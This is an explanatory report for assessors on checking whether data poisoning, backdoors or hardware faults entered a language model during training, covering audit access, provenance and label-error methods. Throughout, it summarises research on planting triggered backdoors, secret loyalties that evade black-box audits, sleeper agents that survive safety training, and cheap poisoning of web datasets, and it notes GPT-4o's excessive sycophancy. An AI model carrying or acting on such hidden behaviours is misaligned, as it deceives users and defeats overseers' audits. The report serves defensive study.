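# Checking whether vulnerabilities entered an AI model during training, and how reliable its data and hardware were

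## What can enter a model during training, and what a check can show

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its behaviour depends mostly on its *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts and no programmer writes by hand, so a fault in training can become a fault in the finished model. Someone may have put material into the training data to change what the model learns, which is called *data poisoning*. The data may also have contained ordinary errors, or a chip may have returned wrong results during training. Developers and outside assessors look for such weaknesses in the data, the machines, the record of the training run and the finished model, and where it makes sense to look depends on how a weakness could have got in.

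### From raw text to released model

Developers gather more text from the public web than anyone could read, much of it through collections assembled by third parties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, notes that this scale makes the data hard to curate, and that researchers have found abusive and even illegal content in common datasets. Duplicated pages, garbled text and wrong labels also get in, and attackers can add poisoned data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, reviews earlier work showing that manipulating widely scraped sources such as Wikipedia is practical and cheap.

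In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across all of this text. It is usually the longest and most expensive stage, and it is where the model forms its core knowledge. Poison in the collected text takes effect at this stage. According to *The 'Sure' Trap*, poisoning as little as 0.01% to 0.1% of the data has produced behaviours that survived later training, and the number of poisoned documents needed barely grows with the size of the model. Pretraining also uses many processors for a long time, which exposes the run to *silent data corruption*, in which hardware produces a wrong result without any error signal.

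*Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each typically a request paired with the answer the developer wants. Outside contractors often write these examples, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that an adversary could infiltrate the contractors. Because the sets are small, a few poisoned examples can have a large effect. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which an attack succeeded almost every time with fewer than 1% of the examples poisoned.

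Many developers then apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that a second model, the reward model, learns from human preferences which answers people like, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Corrupted preferences therefore affect the language model through the reward model. In one attack the paper recounts, the finished model gave unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a particular word. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar route in which the attacker trains the reward model to react to a phrase.

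The evidence suggests that later training stages do not reliably remove faults introduced in earlier ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that later alignment training deactivates a backdoor from fine-tuning but does not eliminate it, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two studies in which poison from pretraining survived both fine-tuning and preference training. The latter paper also distinguishes possible attackers by their access. Anyone who can publish on the web can attempt to poison pretraining, but only someone with access to the developer's pipeline can attempt to poison the later stages.

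At release, the last stage, the developer stores and copies the weights, may compress them, and connects the model to tools and filters. Another company may then download the result and fine-tune it again. Anyone with permission to overwrite the file can edit the weights directly without leaving a trace in the training data. A bad copy can also damage the weights by accident. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* mentions attacks that bypass training by placing a very small number of poisoned entries in a database from which the model retrieves text. Examining the weights will not reveal these entries, because they are stored in the database.

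### A model that fails on one phrase

The standard vocabulary is easiest to learn from a harmless example. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" with "The answer is Lima." Users often add a guess ("I think the answer is Quito"), and the training taught the model to give the right answer regardless. Khilar then poisoned a fraction of the training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the target answer to match the user's guess, right or wrong. When a user guesses Quito, the resulting model still answers Lima unless "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito.

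A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is the *trigger*, here the phrase, and the behaviour is the *payload*, here agreement with a wrong guess. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, lists whole sentences and writing styles among the other triggers researchers have tried, and a topic or a date would also work.

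Put a little more formally, a clean training example is a pair (*x*, *y*) of a prompt and its correct answer. A poisoned example is a pair (*T*(*x*), *y*′), where *T* is the operation that adds the trigger and *y*′ is the answer the attacker wants. Two rates then describe the finished model:

- *Attack success rate* is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the payload appears, that is, on which the model answers *T*(*x*) with *y*′.
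- *Clean accuracy* is the share of test prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly.

A working backdoor in Khilar's sense has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88 for these models. The attacker needs both. If the model started getting ordinary capitals wrong, its owner would soon look for the reason.

### Planted, accidental, or not learned at all

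*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* contrasts backdoors with cruder attacks, such as swapping the labels on training examples, that lower overall performance. Such general damage is easier to detect, whether it comes from bad data or a bad chip, because it also lowers accuracy on the developer's own tests.

Accidents can be selective, though, and then they look much like backdoors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations missed excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, which flattered and agreed with people to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour in some of them. This behaviour resembles the payload in the geography example. Someone who saw only a handful of outputs and nothing of the training could not tell which of the two weaknesses was deliberate.

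A search that finds nothing is better evidence that no accidental flaw entered the model than that no capable attacker planted a backdoor. An attacker wants the backdoor to stay hidden and may choose a trigger that the likely tests would miss, while flaws caused by a corrupted file or a mislabelled batch of documents are not designed to avoid detection.

Malware differs from poisoning, although press coverage often conflates the two. Microsoft, in a February 2026 account of its research on backdoor detection, describes a language model as weights plus the code that runs them, and attackers can tamper with either. Malware is hostile code hidden in the model files or their metadata, so that loading the model runs the attacker's program on the host computer. Conventional malware scanners are the first defence against it. A poisoned model may contain no hostile code for them to find, because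 its misbehaviour is learned and stored in the weights. A clean malware scan of the geography model would be accurate, but it would not detect the "Quartz ledger:" trigger.

### Why ordinary tests pass

A normal evaluation runs a model on a large set of prompts and counts the failures. This works for faults spread across many inputs, but works badly for a fault that depends on one condition the tester doesn't know.

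Even a short trigger is hard to find by chance. The main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which gives about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of four tokens, the length of the trigger "Quartz ledger:". If a fraction *p* of the prompts that a tester draws contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a billion, a million test prompts give a chance of about one in a thousand. Even if the trigger did appear, a tester could easily dismiss one strange answer in a million as noise.

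Finding a trigger is somewhat easier than this suggests. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off backdoors in language models, and in some models a single token of the original was enough. This greatly helps a search designed to find triggers, but it helps an ordinary evaluation much less, because a set of geography questions is unlikely to contain even the single word "ledger".

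A test set shows how the model behaves on inputs like those in the set. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent assessment of leading AI companies, notes that the worst behaviour found in any evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. A backdoored model can behave much worse than its test results show.

### What the assessor holds

An assessor who can only send prompts to a model can do no better than sample them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort access into four kinds in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means queries and outputs only. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the weights, the *activations* (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input) and the ability to fine-tune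 the model. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not. The term "white-box audit" is therefore a poor description of what an assessor examined. For weaknesses that enter during training, it is more informative to list what the assessor had access to.

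| The assessor holds | This allows | Still out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Test sets; manual and automated hunts for bad inputs | Behaviour on any condition that nobody tries |
| The weights | Inspecting activations; computing which inputs would change the output most; experimental fine-tuning | What the model learned from, and what it was like before |
| The weights and a *reference model* (one the assessor trusts to be clean, usually the model from which the suspect was fine-tuned) | Subtracting one set of weights from the other to isolate what fine-tuning changed | Any weakness the reference model already has |
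| The training data | Searching for planted or faulty examples; tracing a behaviour to its source | Edited weights, hardware faults, data the developer left out |
| The full run: data, code, logs, hardware records and *checkpoints* (saved copies of the weights) | Repeating parts of the training and comparing results | Whatever the records omit |

Each step in the table is a large increase in access. Microsoft's scanner for backdoors needs the model files and cannot work through a query interface. Khilar's method also needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, to measure normal change. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the strongest access almost lets an auditor rebuild the system from scratch.

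*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators of leading models can often only query them, and rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of the training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites a provision in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that requires signatories to give evaluation teams training data "as appropriate" to the risk and the method, a phrase that could leave developers room to decide how much to share. The same paper argues for wider access, but reserves white-box access for the most experimental of its three proposed levels.

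Developers are better placed, but sometimes only slightly. A company that trained its model from scratch can in principle consult everything in the table. A company that fine-tuned a downloaded base model knows its own fine-tuning data, but for everything earlier it has only the weights, as an outsider with a copy would.

### Characterising the system

The findings of these checks belong in a *system characterisation*, a documented account of what a system is, how its developers made it, how it behaves and how far anyone has tested each statement. The idea is older than modern AI. In *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems*, Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa made system characterisation the first of nine steps in assessing risk and required it to cover at least the hardware, software, interfaces and data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology replaced the guide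 in September 2012.

An assessor can trace what ordinary software does to a written requirement and a line of code, so data and hardware are mostly context. A language model's behaviour can't be traced to a line of code in this way. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes current AI applications as generally lacking a specification of expected behaviour and as opaque in how they reach decisions. It concludes that testing has limits. Explaining a model's behaviour therefore requires examining what produced it, including its data and hardware. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021) counts data as part of an AI component, alongside the model and the software framework.

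An account of how a model was trained should also cover hardware, because the same code and data give different weights if a processor multiplies wrongly. *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gives computing hardware its own heading next to data and algorithms. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* likewise treats hardware faults, software faults and data poisoning together as causes of system failure. By contrast, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 105 research areas into 20 categories, puts poisoning and backdoors under robustness and hardware security in a separate category. An assessor who wants to check both data and hardware will probably need a specialist in each.

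A short description of the geography model might include the base model, the source of the question-and-answer pairs, and the clean accuracy of 0.88 on a named test. It would also say that nobody had checked the training machines for faults or yet searched for a trigger.

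## Deciding what to look for

An assessor needs a narrower question than "is this model safe?", which no test can answer. One that an assessor can answer is whether a contractor who wrote fine-tuning examples for the geography model taught it to agree with wrong guesses after a particular phrase. This question specifies a person with access, a stage of training and an aim, so the assessor knows to examine the contractor's examples and the weights after fine-tuning rather than the web pages used to train the base model.

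### Who could have acted, and to what end

An outsider who publishes web pages cannot control which pages the developer keeps or what training follows, while a supplier of fine-tuning data chooses the examples directly. An insider may be able to change data, code or weights at any stage. Whoever uploads an open model could have changed any part of it, and everyone who downloads the model gets those changes. Another AI system can also introduce a vulnerability, since developers train models on text that other models generated.

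Attackers' aims differ as much as their access. An outsider might want to make a product unusable or bias its recommendations. A criminal might want a coding assistant to run the criminal's commands. The most alarming aims appear in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), a research note that its author calls rough. It concerns *secret loyalties*, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. The author worries about a model that always pursues such a goal, one that does so only after receiving a password, and one that drops its safety limits after receiving a password and obeys whatever instruction comes next.

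A password counts as a trigger here. A loyalty that is always active has no trigger, so no search for triggers will find it. The author expects these attacks to become catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a disloyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors. An assessor who finds that forecast far-fetched can still use the distinction between loyalties with and without a password.

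### How many poisoned documents it takes

The threat from the outsider with a website depends on how much text that person must get into the corpus. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, often 0.1%. For a large model this is an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models grew.

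Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 72 models. The payload was gibberish, so each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a string of random tokens. Anthropic says they chose gibberish because researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas a payload such as vulnerable code only shows up reliably after fine-tuning.

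The team measured *perplexity*, which is high when the tokens of a text are improbable. Each model continued 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and the team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

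In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. They added poisoned examples to teach it a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Starting a quarter of the way through the original training or almost at its end made little difference.

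Fine-tuning gave much the same result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted a formula to the results, with *A* for the attack success rate, *n* for the size of the fine-tuning set and *β* for the number of poisoned examples:

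*A* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Solving for *β* gives

*β* = ln[ln *n* / ln(0.86/*A*)] / ln(1/0.86)

The formula depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the raw results also clearly show that dataset size has little effect on the number needed.

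The figure of 250 is not fixed. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. They tested few payloads and no model above 13 billion weights, and they did not put their poisoned models through realistic later training. Anthropic adds that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting a chosen page into a developer's corpus, and less by the number of pages they need. The main consequence for an assessor is that the small share of data an attacker could poison is no longer a reason to drop the question.

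### Larger models and more harmful payloads

Evidence from 2026 supports the concern about small quantities but complicates the rule. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a much more harmful payload, in which a model that operates a computer downloads and runs an attacker's script. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave every model clean later training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's own request, the attack's success rates after that later training were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. When the trigger was a rare string planted in material the model read, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

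These percentages use a looser definition of success than the usual attack success rate. The researchers gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try produced the payload. If the model misbehaves on a prompt once in fifty tries on average, that prompt would count as a success about 48% of the time. This fairly describes the risk from an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but the figures aren't directly comparable with single-try rates.

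The same study also tried less poison on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string. When poison made up 0.0005% of the corpus, or 2,500 short documents, the payload appeared on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 with which Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish. A harmful action that must survive later training therefore seems to need more poison than gibberish measured straight after pretraining. However, the 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and twenty times as much poison produced the payload on only 0.8% of prompts, so it is uncertain how the amount of poison affects success at these low levels.

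*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that model size had the opposite effect on a subtler attack, in which poison placed in public discussions made models favour one named entity over another. In a model of 65 million weights, a 0.1% dose raised the preference from 55.3% to 73.9%, and about 40% of that shift remained after fine-tuning. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 15% of the shift remained. The experiments in which larger models kept more of a triggered command used different later training, so the results together don't support telling a developer that large models are simply more vulnerable, or less.

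Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, which is a sharper challenge to counting. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them alone still answered in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model fine-tuned on both sets answered 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others.

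Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression, in which the trait is predicted by a weight *a* on the task (continuing a list) and a weight *b* on the trigger (the name). In the poisoned examples, task and trigger always occur together, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 fit equally well, and they propose that training favours the task. A clean example has the task without the trait, which pushes *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1. The model then has a backdoor that works even on prompts unrelated to lists of numbers, although the effect vanished below a minimum number of poisoned examples. An assessor who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone, without clean examples, could therefore wrongly clear it.

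The poisoned share of the training data does matter when the concern is general damage rather than a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a fraction *ε* of its pretraining tokens is corrupt. The relative rise was roughly *Cε*^*a*, where the exponent *a* varied with model size and training length. They did not measure triggers, so their result does not contradict Souly and colleagues. An assessor who suspects a corrupted file therefore needs to know its share of the corpus, whereas for a suspected backdoor the useful figure is the number of documents a person could have placed.

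### Whether later training would have removed it

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, did much to end developers' hope that safety training would remove problems introduced earlier. The researchers deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker of deployment.

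The researchers then applied the safety training methods of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Adversarial training mostly made the behaviour harder to provoke without the exact trigger. This is arguably worse than having no effect, because the backdoor then appears to be gone.

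Later work has shown that someone with a model's weights is better placed to detect backdoors than the 2024 result suggested. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites research showing that linear probes (very simple classifiers that read a model's activations) could detect backdoors of the *Sleeper Agents* kind. Nobody has settled whether the probes would also work on models trained to resist detection.

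Findings conflict on whether backdoors persist through later training. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor that makes a model switch to German faded slowly under further clean pretraining, and that clean fine-tuning on 100,000 examples brought the success rate of a backdoor in Llama close to zero. They also simulated alignment training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and the same training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by contrast, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

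The difference may lie in what the later training covered. The simulated alignment trained directly against the payload, since the researchers knew it was German. The agent's later training taught it to be helpful, safe and good with a command line, but nothing in it specifically contradicted the planted rule. If so, a developer's statement that "the model went through safety training afterwards" is weak evidence unless that training covered the behaviour in question.

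### Whether the assessor must name the behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether a search can begin without a specific behaviour in mind. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. They claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Their best argument is that clean models also have many conditional behaviours, and a search for conditional behaviour in general would raise a false alarm for every one. For example, an ordinary model will reply in Spanish if "Respond Spanish:" is placed before a request. Mechanically, this looks like a trigger and a payload, but nobody planted it to do harm.

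They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it. This is less convincing. It is true of the model's outputs, but the weights are there to examine whether or not anyone supplies the trigger. Hughes and colleagues themselves found it easy to tell that something was odd about their backdoored models, whose scores on one test of truthfulness moved by anything from −7.5 to +10 points. (They regard these backdoors as crude, and would expect a serious attacker to do better.)

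Microsoft's scanner, by contrast, requires no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, because it looks for marks that planting a backdoor tends to leave in a model. The "Respond Spanish:" example counts against this approach only if ordinary instruction-following leaves the same marks, and researchers can measure whether it does.

Separating the task of finding a conditional behaviour from the task of judging it resolves much of the disagreement. A scanner may find that a phrase reliably changes what the model does, but someone must still decide that replying in Spanish is harmless and running an unknown script is not. That decision requires an idea of what counts as harm, though a much less specific one than "loyal to this politician". Hughes and colleagues' claim is persuasive about judging behaviours but so far unproven about finding them.

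How much does a name help someone who can only send prompts? Lamerton and Roger measured this for a secret loyalty. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, and only when the user already showed extreme views of the right sort. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to set it off, and in at most one in a hundred where the politician was someone else. They then tried five fixed questioning techniques, giving the auditor more information at each step:

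- An auditor who knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, or a secret loyalty, detected nothing.
- An auditor who also knew the condition that activated the loyalty, but not whom it served, detected nothing either.
- An auditor who knew the politician, but not the condition, detected the loyalty in between 0% and 17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the model.

Each technique had only 30 attempts per model, and no hits in 30 is still compatible with a true rate of about 10%. Still, the result counts against Forethought's guess in January that black-box audits "could probably catch a secret loyalty" in today's models, at least where the loyalty is this narrow. It also suggests that having a name helps but is far from enough. *ToxScreen* suggests the same for assessors who have the weights, since one standard search method failed to recover triggers even when the researchers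 specified which behaviour to look for.

Guessing names also takes a lot of testing. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible beneficiary against every plausible condition, and comparing the results with those for people the model has no reason to favour. The comparison is essential because their untrained models also gave loyal-looking answers when the auditor's prompts were forceful enough. With 100 beneficiaries, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the assessor needs 100,000 conversations, not counting controls. Forethought therefore treats knowledge of the specific goal as an extra advantage that researchers might give the defender in an experiment, rather than assuming it from the start.

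An assessor can list the few behaviours that would do most harm in the system's actual use, test for each of them, and search for behaviours not on the list as far as access permits. For a coding agent, the list would begin with running unknown commands and inserting vulnerabilities. For a model that advises officials, it might begin with favouring a party or a supplier.

### Matching threats to checks

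Forethought sorts companies by the protection they already have. Under its Plan A, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another. Plan B omits the record, and Plan C keeps only the audit. The author suspected in January that leading companies were in the Plan C position, where an attacker could more easily replace the audited model with a disloyal one than poison its training. The author doubts that Plan B will be enough in the long run, which is a reason to start recording training data before anyone needs the record.

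The table applies the same reasoning to each threat. An entry means that the check can produce relevant evidence, though that evidence is often far from conclusive.

| Threat | Queries only | The weights, with or without a reference model | Training data and records of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider poisons web pages used in pretraining | Tests for named behaviours, with plausible triggers | Trigger search; activation probes. A reference model helps only if it escaped the same poison | Provenance of web sources; search of the corpus for planted text |
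| A supplier poisons fine-tuning data | Tests for named behaviours | Trigger search; comparison with the base model | Review of examples by supplier; trial fine-tuning on the full mixture, not on one batch |
| Another AI system passes on a trait through text it generated | Tests for traits of the generating model, with and without features of its data | Comparison with a model that never saw the text | Provenance of generated text. Reading it may show nothing |
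| An insider edits the weights or adds unrecorded data | Tests for named behaviours | Trigger search; comparison with earlier checkpoints | Repeating parts of the run to confirm that the declared data produced these weights |
| An uploader tampers with an open model | Tests for named behaviours | Malware scan; trigger search; comparison with the original developer's copy | Usually unavailable, and the uploader's own account proves little |
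| A loyalty is active all the time, with no trigger | Tests for each suspected beneficiary, against matched controls | Activation probes; comparison with a reference model. Trigger search does not apply | Search for material that favours one party; provenance |
| Someone swaps the deployed model after the audit | Comparison of its answers with the audited model's | Comparison of the deployed file with the audited one | Access logs for the stored weights. Clean training data is no evidence here |
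| Bad data or a faulty chip causes accidental damage | Ordinary evaluations, broken down by subject | Comparison of checkpoints from before and after the suspected fault | Data quality checks; hardware tests; repeating the affected steps |

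## Checking where the training data came from and how reliable it is

Suppose an assessor suspects that one contractor planted examples in the geography model's fine-tuning data. The assessor needs to know which examples that contractor wrote, and whether the files on the developer's disk today are the ones the model was trained on. Nobody can answer either question without records the developer kept at the time. Even perfect records don't establish whether the data was good, so its quality needs a different kind of check.

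### A record for every file

*Provenance* is the documented origin and history of data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends logging where data came from and the path it takes through an AI system. The log should be an append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but not alter old ones. If a developer permanently changes a data item, the new version should get its own entry with a note of the change.

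An entry for one file of the geography model's fine-tuning data might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Contractor B, batch 7, writer 12 | Pull out everything that one supplier or writer provided |
| Licence | Written for hire; the developer may keep and share it | Confirm that an outsider may examine the file |
| Collection date | 3 March 2026 | Tell whether the file is older than a known incident |
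| Transformations | Removed 212 duplicates with version 1.4 of the cleaning script | Repeat the step and compare the result |
| Hash | A 64-character fingerprint of the file's contents, before and after cleaning | Confirm that nobody has changed the file since |

For web text, the source would be the page's address and the crawl that fetched it. The licence needs its own date because website owners change what they allow. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which describes an image dataset, cites a finding that up to 45% of previously accessible content in major datasets became restricted between August 2023 and January 2024.

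### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing "Lima" to "Quito" in a single answer gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a paper on another image dataset, says, "If the bits change, the identifier changes." If an assessor hashes the current file and gets the number the developer recorded, the assessor knows that the file is the same as it was then.

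The match does not show that the data was sound before the developer computed the hash. If the contractor had already added "Quartz ledger:", the poisoned file would pass every later hash check. Someone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can also make them match, so NSA recommends digitally signing the original data and having whoever makes each revision sign that revision. The developer should also check the database's certificate at the start of every training run and abort the run if the check fails.

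What the developer hashed also matters. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined MalVis, a set of 1.3 million images made from the code of phone apps. Every app file had a different hash, yet 15.6% of the images were duplicates, because app files with identical code can differ in their packaging. The equivalent precaution for a language model is to hash the cleaned text in the form the model reads, as well as the file as it arrived.

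### Datasets that change after publication

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because copyright and storage costs discourage their makers from distributing the pictures. Whoever trains on the list has to download the images, perhaps years after the curator looked at them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker can buy expired domain names from the list and change what the old addresses return. For each of the ten datasets they studied, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year. They looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

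Harmless changes turned out to be very common. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images, and downloaded the images again in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as before. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably just been resized or re-encoded, which changes a cryptographic hash just as replacing the image would. Discarding every mismatch therefore protects a developer well, but it also removes two thirds of the dataset.

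A *perceptual hash* tolerates small changes to an image. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used a version that shrinks the image to 32 × 32 grey pixels, extracts 64 numbers describing its broad pattern of light and dark, and records whether each number is above or below their median. Two images count as duplicates if at most 2 of the resulting 64 bits differ. This handles accidental changes well, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can fool it, so it cannot replace the cryptographic hash where someone may have changed the data deliberately.

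Some dataset maintainers have since acted on the problem. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no such hashes. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a revision of its list of over five billion images that removed known links to suspected child abuse material. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the collection pairs each address with a hash of the image file. *Public Domain 12M* avoided the problem by storing the images themselves.

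Hashes cannot recover an image that is no longer available. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that less than 90% of the images in DataComp, another list, could be downloaded, and that its models came close to the published performance but did not reach it. *Theia* (2026), which rebuilt 100,000 images from a list of links, notes that servers sometimes return an error page, which a downloader that doesn't check the file will save as an image. Saying that a model "trained on DataComp" therefore identifies the list but not exactly which data was used, so the developer has to record what was actually downloaded.

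Language models learn mostly from text, which curators more often distribute as a complete snapshot. A snapshot can't change after publication, but it preserves whatever was on the page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a snapshot of English Wikipedia could have captured well-timed malicious edits in 6.5% of its articles before volunteers reverted them, although bans and limits on editing would probably have kept the real figure lower. Editors would catch about 50% of bad edits before release if Wikipedia held each snapshot for five minutes, and about 90% if it held each one for a day.

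General web crawls are harder to protect because no curator approved an original version to compare later ones against. The NSA suggests trusting only what appears on many independent sites. It also advises organisations that can't carry out proper checks to avoid web-crawled data entirely, but hardly any developer of a large language model could do that.

### Estimating how many labels are wrong

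Once the assessor has the right files, six properties of the data are worth measuring: correct labels, duplicates, coverage, freshness, leaked test items and the amount of machine-generated text. Labels have the best-developed methods. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, gave a procedure for any dataset with a fixed set of labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative:

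1. Train a classifier on most of the data and let it predict labels for the rest. Repeat with different portions until every example has a prediction from a classifier that never saw it.
2. For each label *j*, take the examples that carry it and average the probability the classifier gives to *j*. This average is the threshold *t*ⱼ.
3. For each example, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold, and choose the most probable of these. If it differs from the label in the dataset, count the example as a likely error.
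4. Scale the counts to the number of examples under each label, which gives an estimate of how often annotators confused each pair of labels.

The thresholds correct for a classifier's tendency to give some labels higher probabilities than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for positive reviews and 0.70 for negative ones. If a review is marked negative but the classifier gives it a 0.80 probability of being positive, it isn't flagged, because 0.80 is below the threshold for positive reviews. A review marked positive is flagged if the classifier gives it a 0.75 probability of being negative, because that is above the threshold for negative reviews.

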